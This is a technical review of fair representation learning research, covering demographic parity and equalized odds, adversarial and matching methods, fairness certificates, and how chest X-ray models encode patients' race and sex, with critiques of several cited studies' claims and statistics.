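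Equal error rates still meant that a positive prediction was less reliable for women. Lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University give Chouldechova's formula for this:

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot\text{TPR},$$

where FPR and TPR are the false and true positive rates and PPV is the share of positive predictions that are correct. The within-outcome model was 81% accurate. If it was equally accurate for both labels, the formula gives a PPV of 0.87 for men and 0.52 for women. That is a difference of 0.36 before rounding, close to the measured 0.34.

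No method removed all the group information from $Z$, but the X-ray models lost most of it with little loss in diagnostic performance. Under within-outcome matching, the probe AUC for sex fell from 0.98 to about 0.6, while the AUC for diagnosis fell by less than 0.01. Parikh and colleagues conclude that ordinary training encodes more about groups than accurate prediction requires, and that designers should remove the excess instead of trying to remove all group information.

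### Results that fit the theory less well

Overall matching also reduced the equalized odds gap on COMPAS and both X-ray tasks. Parikh and colleagues stress that their models matched the groups only approximately, and they suggest that incomplete matching also explains why earlier studies found matching helpful. They had some direct evidence from a separate X-ray experiment, in which adversarial training left an equalized odds gap of only 0.03 for edema, although probes could still recover sex with an AUC of 0.95.

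This explanation is only partly convincing. The equalized odds gap for edema was 0.02 with overall matching at about half strength and 0.05 at full strength. But probes recovered sex about equally well at both settings, with AUCs of 0.63 and 0.62, so the information about sex left in $Z$ can't explain the difference.

The demographic parity gap explains it better. Equal error rates are compatible with only one size of parity gap, which is roughly the gap of the within-outcome models, about 0.05 for edema. The ordinary model's gap was 0.15, so it exaggerated the difference between men and women. Half-strength matching reduced the gap to 0.07, close to the right size, and full-strength matching reduced it to 0.01. Cardiomegaly followed the same pattern. On COMPAS, overall matching reduced the gap from 0.21 to 0.02, below the within-outcome model's 0.10. The ordinary Dutch model's gap of 0.30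 was already close to the within-outcome model's 0.27, so overall matching had little to correct and could make the gap much too small.

Adult doesn't fit this account. Its parity gap also started far above the within-outcome value, but overall matching raised its equalized odds gap from 0.28 to 0.40. The matching method is the likely cause. It pairs categorical profiles by rank and ignores labels, so it can separate people with the same label more than parity requires.

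The method also accounts for much of the lost accuracy. When Parikh and colleagues matched only the Dutch model's final score, the parity gap was the same as when they matched $Z$, but the AUC was 0.81 instead of 0.71. With the original Dutch base rates, the two groups' error rates summed to 0.70 under overall matching, while the minimum under Zhao and Gordon's theorem is only about 0.30. Most of the loss came from matching more of $Z$ than parity needed, or from matching it badly, though Parikh and colleagues attribute it to the theorem's bound.

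The results also depend on the cut-off. At a cut-off of 0.5, overall matching raised the equalized odds gap on the Dutch data but lowered it on the other four tabular datasets, including from 0.39 to 0.06 on Adult. Parikh and colleagues attribute the drops on Adult, Taiwan credit and COMPAS to the matched models making few positive predictions at this cut-off. That is right for Adult, where accuracy was 78%, about the same as predicting a low income for everybody. It doesn't explain the drop from 0.27 to 0.19 on Communities and Crime, where they say their finding holds at both cut-offs.

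Within-outcome matching worsened the equalized odds gap on Communities and Crime, from 0.20 to 0.28. Parikh and colleagues attribute this to the small sample, since one of the cells they compared had fewer than 80 communities. Their explanation is plausible because the standard deviation across the three runs was 0.16, which also makes the result weak evidence of whether matching helps or harms on this dataset.

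More seriously, the paper gives two conflicting sets of within-outcome results for the tabular data. In the main results, the equalized odds gap on Adult is 0.08, but in the seed-by-seed results for what should be the same runs, it is 0.41, 0.41 and 0.48. The figures for ordinary training and overall matching agree in both places. If the seed-by-seed figures are right, within-outcome matching was no better than ordinary training on the Dutch and Taiwan data, only slightly better on COMPAS and worse on Adult. The X-ray results have no such conflict, so they are the better evidence for within-outcome matching.

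### When base rates change after deployment

A bank may train a model in good years and use it in a recession. Suppose that in the good years half of group 0 and a fifth of group 1 would repay. The bank approves 60% of the repayers and 20% of the defaulters in group 0, and 80% and 30% in group 1. Both groups then have an approval rate of 40%, which satisfies demographic parity. If only a quarter of group 0 would repay in the recession and nothing else changes, the group's approval rate drops to 30% and the same model no longer satisfies demographic parity.

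A change in base rates changes the mix of repayers and defaulters in each group, so overall distributions of $Z$ that matched before generally no longer match. Within-outcome matching still holds, and so does equalized odds, because the distributions of $Z$ among repayers and among defaulters stay the same.

Parikh and colleagues trained models on data in which the groups had equal base rates, then evaluated them as the base rates moved apart. Under overall matching, the demographic parity gap rose from 0.02 to 0.19. Under within-outcome matching, the equalized odds gap stayed small, falling from 0.05 to 0.03, while the demographic parity gap rose from 0.01 to 0.32. Calibration differences between the groups grew for every method, including ordinary training, because the scores still reflected the base rates in the training data.

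This protection requires that people with a given label look the same before and after the change. A recession that bankrupts borrowers with good credit histories would break that condition. New diagnostic criteria that fit one group better, an example from the paper, might also break it, since they would change which patients count as ill. In an earlier, purely theoretical version of the work, *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?*, Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues (2023) worry especially about medicine, where a model may match the groups in researchers' carefully selected test data but not among a hospital's real patients.

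*Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) proposes estimating each group's new base rate and choosing the cut-offs again when only the base rates have changed. This avoids retraining the model.

### When equal representations hide different illness

Patients with the same label can be very different. Suppose that among people with a disease, 80% of group 0 and 40% of group 1 have a severe case, and that $Z$ is high for severe cases and low for mild ones. Within-outcome matching requires the same share of high values among the sick in both groups. To achieve this, the encoder could give a low value to half of the severe patients in group 0, or a high value to two-thirds of the mild patients in group 1. Either way, the same value of $Z$ would no longer indicate the same severity in both groups, and a hospital that used it to decide whom to treat first would make some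 severely ill patients wait behind mildly ill ones.

Petersen and colleagues make a related argument that if one group's cases are harder to diagnose because breast or fat tissue obscures more of the image, a good model should be less confident about that group's patients, even when the disease is the same. Matching removes this difference in confidence.

An encoder could also satisfy the condition by discarding severity, which would at least treat patients with similar images alike. But severe cases are often easier to detect, so a $Z$ without information about severity would probably be worse for diagnosis. Equalized odds in the decisions is a much weaker requirement. It only requires the groups to have equal true and false positive rates at one cut-off, so the scores on either side can still reflect how ill people are. Parikh and colleagues constructed the severity problem as an illustration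 and did not measure how often it arises.

### Treating similar people differently

In the general setup of Parikh and colleagues, the encoder does not receive group membership. But the flows in their tabular experiments use it, since each group has its own encoder, and the X-ray flows are adapted from the same method. The proofs still hold, because they only require that the classifier after $Z$ ignores the group. Using group membership does change how to interpret the comparison with ordinary training, which had no access to it. With the flows, a man and a woman with identical records can get different decisions even though $Z$ reveals little about sex.

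Petersen and colleagues argue that matching often requires this kind of unequal treatment. If a disease looks different in two groups and the encoder must produce the same distribution for both, it may have to place similar patients from different groups far apart. They think many people who object to encoded group information are really worried about similar patients getting different predictions. A more direct remedy would be a model whose prediction stays the same when only the patient's group changes. This is hard to define for medical images because changing a patient's sex would also change the anatomy, and someone has to decide which of those changes count.

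Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022), in *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, found unequal treatment in networks that never received group membership. They trained image classifiers on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, with a penalty on the demographic parity gap. For each of 72 pairs of a target and a sensitive attribute, they trained models at 12 penalty strengths and then fitted a linear probe to the last layer to predict the sensitive attribute. In 71 of the 72 cases, the probe tended to be more accurate when the penalty was stronger. In models that predicted whether a face was "attractive", the probe identified gender with up to 98% accuracy.

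To check whether the networks used this information, Lohaus and colleagues trained another network with two outputs, one for the target and one for gender. A weighted sum of the two outputs reproduced the penalised network's decisions about as well as retraining that network with a new random seed did. They replaced each person's gender output with the typical value for the other gender. For the networks closest to parity, this changed up to 30% of decisions, whereas retraining changed only about 7%. In effect, the networks had learned to recognise gender and apply different cut-offs to men and women. Lohaus and colleagues argue that this is likely unlawful in many settings in the United States, where a 1991 amendment to the Civil Rights Act prohibits different cut-off scores by race or sex in employment tests.

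Parikh and colleagues cite this study by Lohaus and colleagues to support the claim that matching $Z$ leads to unequal treatment, but the study applied its penalty to the predictions, not to $Z$. Lohaus and colleagues do not expect their results to hold for fair representation learning, which removes group information from the last layer. They leave open whether such models separate the groups in earlier layers.

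The study is more relevant to the claim that a larger representation gap goes with more unequal decisions. The opposite happened in these networks, where the two groups' representations became easier to tell apart as the penalty brought their approval rates closer together.

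## Recovering group membership from representations that were meant to hide it

Lohaus and colleagues penalised predictions, so nothing in their training pushed group information out of $Z$. Adversarial training does, but Elazar and Goldberg (2018) showed in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* that the information can remain even when the adversary does no better than chance.

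Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained small networks on tweets. One task was to predict the mood of emoji they had deleted from the tweet, and another was to predict whether the tweet mentioned another user. The sensitive attributes were the tweet author's race, gender and age. Labels and groups were balanced, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. After adversarial training, they froze the encoder and trained a new probe to predict the sensitive attribute from the representation $Z$, using the same architecture as the adversary and the same tweets.

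When the task was mood and the attribute was race, the adversary ended at 49.0% accuracy and the new probe reached 56.0%. The last column below gives the smallest total variation distance compatible with the probe's accuracy.

| Task and attribute | Probe accuracy, no adversary | Probe accuracy, adversarial training | Distance still left, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mood, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 0.12 |
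| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 0.26 |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 0.17 |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 0.15 |

Much of the difference is probably because the adversary had to adapt to an encoder that changed at every step, while the new probe worked on a fixed one. Larger adversaries and heavier penalties helped in some cases and made things worse in others. Using five adversaries at once lowered the figure for mood and race to 54.8%, but with ten the network could not learn its main task. These networks were very small by current standards, and the race labels came partly from the words in the tweets, which made race unusually easy to recover.

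Sometimes a representation seems to hide group membership only because its coordinates are badly scaled. Gupta, Ferber and colleagues (2021), in *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation*, tested two adversarial methods on Adult. A probe with the adversary's architecture could not predict sex from $Z$, but the same kind of probe predicted it easily after they subtracted each coordinate's mean and divided by its standard deviation. This step is routine before training any classifier, so a bank that bought this data would probably undo the protection by accident. Adding a similar normalisation step to the adversary during training made little difference.

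### Layers that cannot remove information

Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024), in *10 Years of Fair Representations*, argue that many of these methods could not have worked even with a perfect adversary. Suppose a layer never gives two different inputs the same output. Anyone who knows the weights can then undo the layer, recover $X$ from $Z$, and guess the group from $X$. The representation therefore contains exactly as much information about the group as the original data did:

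$$I(Z;A) = I(X;A).$$

The total variation distance between the groups does not change either, so the most unequal classifier possible on $Z$ is as unequal as the most unequal one possible on the raw records.

Their theorem covers deterministic networks, which give a person the same $Z$ every time, with one-to-one activation functions such as tanh. Their claim that it holds even when a layer has fewer coordinates than its input is too broad, because the layer multiplies the input by a matrix of weights before applying the activation function, and this multiplication can give different people the same output. A layer that computes $\tanh(x_1 + x_2)$ gives the same output for $(0, 1)$ and $(1, 0)$, and a layer that gives a column zero weight ignores that column. If there are finitely many possible inputs, though, almost any choice of weights gives each input a different output. The theorem therefore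 describes what usually happens well, but it does not prove that training could never remove the information.

There are three other ways out:

- ReLU, a common activation function, turns every negative number into zero, so people with different negative values become identical.
- Rounding merges people whose values are close. If $Z$ has ten coordinates and each is rounded to 0 or 1, there are only 1,024 possible representations. Computers always round a little, but normally far too little to matter.
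- Noise gives the same person a different $Z$ on each draw. The possible values for different people overlap, and nobody can recover $X$ with certainty.

These only make removal possible. The training still has to merge or blur people from different groups, and not just any people.

### An audit of eight methods

Cerrato and colleagues then tested eight methods in practice on Adult, COMPAS, German credit, a bank's marketing records, and census income data from Alaska and Hawaii. For each method and dataset, they made 15 random splits of the data, tuned the settings, and retrained at 11 fairness weights from zero to the maximum, for a total of about 225,000 model fits. They then gave the second-to-last layer of each retrained model to an automated tool that searches many kinds of classifier for the one that best predicts the group, which took another 110,000 fits.

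The methods were about equally good when judged by their decisions, which generally became more equal at larger fairness weights, but their representations differed in how much group information they kept. Four deterministic methods kept it at many or all fairness weights: an adversarial network, a pair of normalizing flows, a network with an MMD penalty, and the prototypes of Zemel and colleagues. The other four lost it at high weights, with the tool's AUC approaching 0.5. Two of these were variational autoencoders, which add noise, and two were versions of a network whose hidden units are either on or off, one with random units and one with rounding alone.

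The version with rounding alone is deterministic and still lost the group information, so noise is evidently not essential. The original prototype design assigns each person to a prototype at random, but the library version that Cerrato and colleagues used returned the same continuous values on every call, so it had neither noise nor rounding to hide group membership.

Using ReLU in the adversarial network did not help much, as the tool's success at predicting the group hardly changed with the fairness weight. One obstacle, according to Cerrato and colleagues, is that when the inputs are discrete, the information $Z$ carries about the group can take only finitely many values. It stays constant under most small changes to the weights and then jumps, so the gradient cannot guide training.

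This is strong evidence against trusting the audited deterministic methods, but weaker evidence against determinism itself, because the eight methods differ in many ways besides noise and rounding. Cerrato and colleagues also tuned each method for accuracy with the fairness term switched off, and settings chosen to hide group membership might have hidden it better. Removing group information also involved a tradeoff, since the deterministic methods were generally more accurate and varied less between runs.

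Decisions can look fair even when $Z$ still reveals the group. Cerrato and colleagues suggest that the classifier that turns $Z$ into a decision may simply be weak. The bank in the first example had true and false positive rates of 0.90 and 0.20 and a demographic parity gap of 0.21. A worse classifier on the same $Z$, with rates of 0.70 and 0.40, has a gap of 0.09. The representation is unchanged, so another bank that trained a classifier with the original rates would have the 0.21 gap again. Cerrato and colleagues did not test this explanation, and a strong classifier that happens to ignore the directions in which the groups differ would produce the same pattern.

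The leftover information about group membership may do no harm if a bank trains one model and uses only that model. It matters when a credit bureau gives $Z$ to other people, and this kind of sharing was the main argument for fair representations.

### New tasks

Pouget, Jovanović and colleagues (2024) tested that selling point in *Back to the Drawing Board for Fair Representation Learning*. They complain that most papers train an encoder for one task and then evaluate it on the same task. A designer could then replace $Z$ with the final yes-or-no prediction and score just as well, even though that prediction would be useless for other tasks.

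Pouget and colleagues' benchmark has two datasets: 183,896 census records, where the sensitive attribute is sex, and 218,415 health records, where it is age. Each dataset has its usual task and four new ones. They measured how related two tasks are by the share of people with the same label in both, which ranged from 50% to 86%. They trained five methods using only the usual task's labels, froze the encoders, and then trained a new classifier for each task with no fairness term.

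All five did reasonably well on new tasks that resembled the old one. They did worse on weakly related tasks, and in the health data some of the supposedly fair representations led to larger demographic parity gaps than a model trained on the raw records. That model's gaps were between 0.17 and 0.24 on the three least related health tasks.

If the distributions of $Z$ had matched between groups, no rule on $Z$ would have had a gap on any task. A new classifier with a gap of 0.25 means that the total variation distance between them is at least 0.25, however small the gap was on the old task.

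Removing information from a representation can make a classifier less fair than leaving it all in. Suppose a blood test predicts some condition well and has the same distribution among older and younger patients. The number of past hospital stays predicts the condition weakly and is much higher among older patients. A model with the full record relies on the blood test and treats the age groups almost alike. An encoder trained for a different task may discard the blood test and keep a less precise version of the hospital stays. A new classifier trained on the encoder's output can then use only the hospital stays, so it sorts patients largely by age.

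Transfer sometimes goes well. In Madras and colleagues' experiment, matching reduced the average equalized odds gap on ten new medical conditions. Pouget and colleagues also tried rewarding encoders for keeping enough information to reconstruct the input. This helped one tree-based method considerably on weakly related tasks but hurt it on closely related ones, and the gains for two others were minor.

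### New populations

A representation that makes the groups' distributions match perfectly in one population can still fail to do so in another. Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021) prove in *Impossibility results for fair representations* that no useful representation guarantees demographic parity in every population.

No useful representation can be safe for every population. To be useful, a representation must allow at least one classifier that approves some person and refuses another. If those two people belong to different groups, then in a population made up half of people like the first and half of people like the second, one group's approval rate is 100%, the other's is zero, and the gap is 1. If they belong to the same group, the classifier must treat anyone from the other group differently from one of them, and a population split evenly between people like that one and people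 like the person from the other group also has a gap of 1.

This is consistent with the proof that matching works, because matching depends on both the encoder and the population. In the papers with positive results, the designer can see the population used to measure fairness. Lechner and colleagues think this is rarely realistic, because applicants differ between universities, bank branches and years.

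One of the paper's examples is misleading. In it, a training set has 10,000 people from one group and 20,000 from the other, while a bank branch has 80 applicants from the first and 37 from the second. The paper attributes the problem to this change in ratio. But demographic parity compares the approval rate within each group, which does not depend on the group's size. The guarantee breaks when different kinds of people apply, as when a recession leaves one group with fewer people who would repay.

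The theorem also allows for the worst possible population. But if the distribution of $Z$ in each group moves by a total variation distance of at most $\rho$, then by the triangle inequality the largest possible gap grows by at most $2\rho$. A designer who can justify an estimate of $\rho$ therefore still has a guarantee, though a weaker one. Such an estimate is hard to justify before anyone has seen the new applicants.

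Equalized odds can be impossible to guarantee for two tasks at once, even when the population stays the same. Suppose a credit bureau wants one representation $Z$ that allows perfect predictions of both repaying a loan and keeping a job. The perfect predictor of repayment is then one of the rules available on $Z$, so it must satisfy equalized odds when the label is keeping a job, and vice versa. The two labels divide people into four types. Together, the two conditions require the ratios between these types to be the same in both groups, so the base rates must be the same too. Lechner and colleagues conclude that when base rates differ in either task, no representation can allow perfect predictions of both tasks and guarantee equalized odds for both. They overlook the trivial case in which one task is the exact opposite of the other, such as repaying and defaulting. The requirement of perfect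 accuracy is a more serious limitation, because no real lender achieves it.

### Certificates

The solution is to compute an upper limit on the demographic parity gap of any classifier that could be trained on $Z$, rather than test particular classifiers. A probe cannot establish this limit because a better probe may always turn up.

*Learning Smooth and Fair Representations* examines when a finite sample is enough to certify that a representation $Z$ hides group membership. If the encoder gives every possible person a unique $Z$, a sample contains no information about the next person's group. $Z$ may completely determine the group, but an auditor who has never seen that value can only guess. The paper proves that certification requires the chi-squared mutual information between a person's data $X$ and $Z$ to be finite. This quantity measures how far the distribution of $Z$ for one person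 is from the distribution for the whole population, and for a deterministic encoder with $K$ possible outputs it equals $K - 1$. One-to-one encoders on continuous data keep all the group information and, because this quantity is infinite for them, are also impossible to certify.

The paper's remedy is to add normally distributed noise to $Z$. The audit's average error is then at most

$$2\,e^{r^2/2\sigma^2}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_0}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{n_1}}\right),$$

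where $r$ is the greatest length of $Z$ before the noise, $\sigma$ is the noise's standard deviation, and $n_0$ and $n_1$ are the numbers of people in the two groups. With 10,000 people in each group and $r = \sigma$, this is 0.07. With $r = 3\sigma$ it is 3.6, which is worthless, because no gap can exceed 1. The theory needs noise about as large as the signal.

In experiments, the method did better than the formula suggests. On artificial data shaped like two rolled-up sheets, an adversarial method's own auditor measured a gap of 0.05, while a later classifier reached 0.79. With noise, the auditor measured 0.08 and the later classifier reached 0.13, although the error in reconstructing the data rose from 0.09 to 1.19. The certificate was then much closer to the truth but still too low, which more noise fixed on the artificial data.

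In *FARE*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2022) object that such a result holds only on average over possible samples, while a company has just one. Their method restricts $Z$ to a short list of values by using a decision tree to sort people into leaves and giving everybody in a leaf the same representation. They train the tree so that each leaf has mostly one label but a mixture of groups.

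Suppose there are three leaves, which hold 50%, 30% and 20% of group 0 and 30%, 30% and 40% of group 1. A yes-or-no classifier can only approve or refuse whole leaves, so there are eight possible rules. The largest gap in approval rates that any future classifier using these leaves can produce between the groups is 0.20, which results from approving the third leaf alone or the last two.

The true shares are unknown, so the certificate has to allow for sampling error. Jovanović and colleagues put one confidence limit on the overall size of each group, another on the mix of groups in each leaf, and a third on the average over leaves. The resulting limit has at most a 5% chance of being too low. This holds for any later classifier and any data distribution, provided the sample is drawn independently from the population where $Z$ will be used. It also requires that the encoder be fixed in advance.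 If a company trains a hundred encoders and uses the same data to pick the one with the best certificate, the chance of error is larger.

For one encoder on the health data, the measured gap was 0.26 and the certificate was 0.39. The researchers trained 24 more classifiers on the same $Z$, half of them designed to discriminate, and all had gaps below the certificate. The certificates were looser on five new medical tasks. Where the measured gap was at most 0.20, they ranged from 0.48 to 0.73, and where it was at most 0.05, they ranged from 0.12 to 0.57. Part of the difference arises because the certificate covers the worst possible classifier, while the measured gap comes from one trained only for accuracy.

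The short list loses some information. The best accuracy was up to 1.5 percentage points below that of an unprotected model. Pouget and colleagues found that the certificate generally could not be computed with more than about 200 leaves, and their reconstruction version often used more than that.

In *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, October 2025), the user first chooses the largest acceptable gap between groups and the acceptable chance of exceeding it. The method then tries to learn a representation that meets both limits.

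1. It trains a candidate encoder on most of the data.
2. It freezes the encoder and trains an adversary to guess the group from $Z$.
3. It runs the adversary on people it has held back, treats the guesses as decisions, and computes an upper confidence limit on their demographic parity gap.
4. If the limit is below the user's threshold, it releases the encoder. Otherwise it reports that it found no solution, and it does not try again on the same held-back people, since repeated attempts would eventually pass by luck.

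When allowed a 10% chance of failure, the method stayed within its threshold in at least 90% of runs on three datasets, with thresholds as low as 0.04 on the Adult dataset. It also returned an encoder in at least 90% of runs. Several older methods, including those of Madras and colleagues and Gupta and colleagues, met the thresholds on validation data but often exceeded them on test data. The tree-based method also kept its gaps low, but Luo and colleagues report that the bounds it certified were often several times the desired threshold.

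The tighter limits depend on a stronger assumption, that the adversary in step 2 is the best possible one. In practice it is a trained network, and the same assumption failed for Elazar and Goldberg. The guarantee also requires independent samples and enough people for a standard t-test. Training the adversary after freezing the encoder removes one known cause of the failure, but a buyer with a better classifier could still exceed the limit. The tests are also weaker evidence than they appear, because each setting had only 20 runs. A method that failed 20% of the time would have two or fewer failures in about one in five such experiments. I would trust the tree's looser limit more, at least against a buyer who wants to discriminate.

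Neither certificate resolves the objection that Lechner and colleagues raised. Luo and colleagues note that theirs holds under any change in the labels, because it never uses them, but they leave changes in the features or the groups to future work. If the distribution of $Z$ moved by 0.10 in each group, the tree's certificate would rise from 0.39 to 0.59.

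## Medical images with deliberately biased training data

In a hospital, the network that computes a representation usually makes the diagnosis too, so information about a patient's group matters only if it changes the diagnosis. A credit bureau, by contrast, has to worry about what strangers could do with a representation. Researchers began studying the medical problem after finding that medical images contain more information about patients than radiologists had thought.

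### What X-ray models encode

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays. The networks achieved AUCs between 0.91 and 0.99, even on X-rays from hospitals that had not supplied training data. Radiologists are not known to be able to do this. Obvious differences between the groups did not explain the result, since body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and diagnoses with at most 0.61. The networks still did well on images filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays.

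Those networks were trained to predict race, but Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, examined networks trained only to detect disease. They froze each network and trained a new last layer to predict race, which amounts to a linear probe. For comparison, they did the same with a network trained on everyday photographs and one with random weights. The table gives the probes' AUCs on CheXpert for telling each racial group from the others.

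| Network under the probe | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to detect disease, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Trained to detect disease, White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Trained on everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Random weights | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The network trained on photographs had no X-rays in its training data, yet its features predicted race as well as those of the disease detectors. A successful probe therefore doesn't show that a network learned about race while learning to detect disease, let alone that it uses race in a diagnosis.

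On CheXpert, the disease detectors classified 23% of ill Black patients as healthy, compared with 20% of ill White patients. On MIMIC-CXR, the figures were 25% and 19%. When Glocker and colleagues resampled the test images so that the racial groups had the same size, ages and disease rates, the difference disappeared on CheXpert and shrank to one percentage point on MIMIC-CXR, so most of it had come from the mix of patients in the test set. A gap in detecting pleural effusion, fluid around the lungs, remained after resampling. On CheXpert, the model detected 72% of the cases among Black patients and 78% among White patients. Glocker and colleagues found no strong evidence that the models used race, though they warn that their methods could miss a weak effect.

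### Whether stronger encoding goes with larger gaps

*Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (2023) proposed a more direct check, which is to train many versions of a model and see whether those that encode more about a group also treat it more unequally. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, applied this check to 3,456 networks they trained on MIMIC-CXR, covering four diagnostic tasks, four attributes and six training methods. Their fairness gap was the difference between two groups in the share of ill patients whom the model missed. The gap reached 30 percentage points between the youngest and oldest adults.

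Networks that encoded more about a group had larger disparities. The correlations ran from 0.59, for sex and collapsed lungs, to 0.82, for age and the "no finding" label. This is the best evidence in medicine that the representation gap predicts disparity. It is weaker evidence that the gap causes disparity, because the networks differed in settings such as the learning rate, and a setting that changes how much a network learns overall could increase both.

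Newer studies have not found the same pattern. *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (Gupta, Stanley and De Sousa Ribeiro, 2026) compared ways of building disease classifiers on one frozen network. Classifiers built on the network's early layers, which encoded race most weakly, had the largest performance gaps. *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used linear regression to remove one attribute at a time from frozen representations, then retrained the classifiers.

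| Attribute removed | Probe AUC before removal | Average loss of AUC in detecting findings |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.94 | Less than 0.001 |
| Race | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.77 | 0.018 |

Sex was the easiest attribute to recover, but the classifiers' performance hardly depended on it. Removing heart failure, atrial fibrillation and age together lowered AUC by 0.026 and did not narrow the gaps between the sexes or between age groups.

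These results conflict less with those of Yang and colleagues than they seem to. Kim and colleagues measured the gap as a difference in AUC, which depends only on how well a model ranks patients within each group. If a network used sex to lower every woman's score by the same amount, it would miss more ill women at a fixed cut-off, but the AUC for women would not change. The removal was also only linear, and a nonlinear probe could still recover sex from the altered representations with an AUC of 0.97 and race with an AUC of 0.91.

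### Whether removal carries over to new hospitals

Two of the six methods in Yang and colleagues' study trained the network against an adversary that tried to predict the patient's group. At the original hospital, these methods could close the gap between groups in missed diagnoses with little loss of AUC. But for the "no finding" label, models with smaller gaps in missed diagnoses tended to have larger gaps in calibration, with a correlation of −0.85 between the two gaps for age.

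Yang and colleagues then tested the models on five other X-ray collections, from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Models that were fair at the first hospital were often unfair elsewhere. Across 16 combinations of diagnosis and attribute, the correlation between a model's fairness gap at the first hospital and its gap elsewhere was negative in five and weak in three more. In one combination it was 0.98, so the gap at the first hospital closely predicted the gap elsewhere.

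Choosing the model whose $Z$ contained the least group information led to smaller gaps at new sites, on average, than choosing the model with the smallest gap at the original site. Adversarial removal also did best of the six methods. Yang and colleagues report p-values as small as $10^{-117}$ for these comparisons, but they had only 42 combinations of site, diagnosis and attribute, too few to produce such a number. They seem to have treated 1,000 bootstrap resamples of the same results as independent evidence. The advantage may well be real, but it is much less certain than the p-values suggest.

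Sun, Li and Sun (2026), in *Representation Disentanglement for Fair Chest X-Ray Diagnosis*, report that their method left 59% less demographic structure in CheXpert representations than ordinary training did, with a slightly lower AUC. They devised the measure behind the 59% figure themselves, and it describes the representations rather than the diagnoses.

### Three sources of bias in a dataset

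Removal seems to help in some studies and not in others. One explanation, from *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, is that the result depends on why group and label are related in the training data and whether that relation still holds where the model will be used.

Write $D$ for whether a patient really has the disease and $Y$ for the recorded label. The paper divides an image into $X_D$, the features that the disease causes, and $X_A$, the features that group membership causes. In a photograph of a skin lesion, $X_D$ might be the lesion and $X_A$ the colour of the surrounding skin. A dataset is unbiased, in the paper's sense, if $X_A$ adds nothing to the prediction once $X_D$ is known:

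$$Y \perp X_A \mid X_D.$$

A dataset can violate this condition in three basic ways. The examples come from *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (Jones and Glocker, 2025).

- The disease looks different in one group (a presentation disparity). Clinics in one region refer patients for ultrasound later than clinics in another, so the scans show a more advanced stage.
- The disease is more common in one group (a prevalence disparity). Unequal access to healthcare leaves patients of one race with more of it.
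- One group's labels follow different rules (an annotation disparity). A language model extracts the labels from radiologists' reports, and its accuracy depends on the language of the report.

A prevalence disparity makes $X_A$ useful because the same shadow on an X-ray then indicates a higher risk of disease in one group than in the other. A network that recognises the group can therefore predict the label better than one that uses only the shadow. This difference in risk is also why within-outcome matching conflicts with calibration.

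Whether it should do so is a medical judgement. If the disease is rarer in one group, the two risks differ, and hiding the group would make the prediction wrong for at least one group. The paper assumes that all three disparities are spurious and leaves it to experts to check this in each case. The training data can't show whether the assumption is right, because opposing causal explanations can fit the same data equally well, as Jones and Glocker point out. Hardt and colleagues' two worlds illustrated the same problem for credit scores.

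### Why removal cannot help on familiar data

The paper's theorem concerns two aims. Removal is effective if the ordinary representation contains group information in the training data and the matched one contains none:

$$I(A; Z_{\text{ord}}) > I(A; Z_{\text{fair}}) = 0.$$

It is harmless if, in the test data, the matched representation is as informative about the label as the whole image:

$$I(Y; Z_{\text{fair}}) = I(Y; X_D, X_A).$$

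According to the theorem, no method can achieve both when the training and test data have the same distribution. The proof has four steps.

1. $Z_{\text{fair}}$ contains no group information, so it cannot depend on $X_A$ and must be a function of $X_D$ alone.
2. Suppose the training data are unbiased. Then $X_A$ is no help in predicting the label, ordinary training ignores it, and $Z_{\text{ord}}$ has no group information to remove. Effective removal therefore requires biased training data.
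3. The information in the image splits into two parts, $I(Y; X_D, X_A) = I(Y; X_D) + I(Y; X_A \mid X_D)$. A function of $X_D$ can supply at most the first part. Harmless removal therefore requires the second part to be zero, which means that the test data are unbiased.
4. One distribution cannot be both biased and unbiased.

Zhao and Gordon's bound covers only differences in base rates but gives a minimum number of errors. This theorem covers every source of bias but does not quantify the loss.

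Step 1 is too strong, because a representation can depend on $X_A$ and still have the same distribution in both groups. Suppose a disease raises the brightness of an image by 1, membership of group 1 also raises it by 1, the disease is equally common in both groups, and body shape reveals the group perfectly. Subtracting 1 from the brightness of every image with group 1's body shape gives a $Z$ that has the same distribution in both groups and predicts the label as well as the whole image does. An ordinary network might store brightness and body shape separately and do the subtraction only in its last layer. Its representation would then reveal the group, and matching could remove that information without making predictions less accurate. Balunović and colleagues' example with four clusters works in the same way.

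A representation is computed from the image, so it can't contain more information about the label than the image does. With unlimited training data, matching representations between groups therefore can't make a model more accurate than the best ordinary model on patients like those in the training set. Matching can improve accuracy only if training data are scarce or if the patients to be diagnosed differ from those in the training set.

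### The assumption about ordinary training

Step 2 assumes that ordinary training keeps the features needed for the task and ignores the rest. The researchers concede that this may not hold when a network has too little data or has not learned the task well. Matching might then help even on unbiased data, by narrowing what the network can learn. The researchers doubt that this matters for large networks trained on large datasets.

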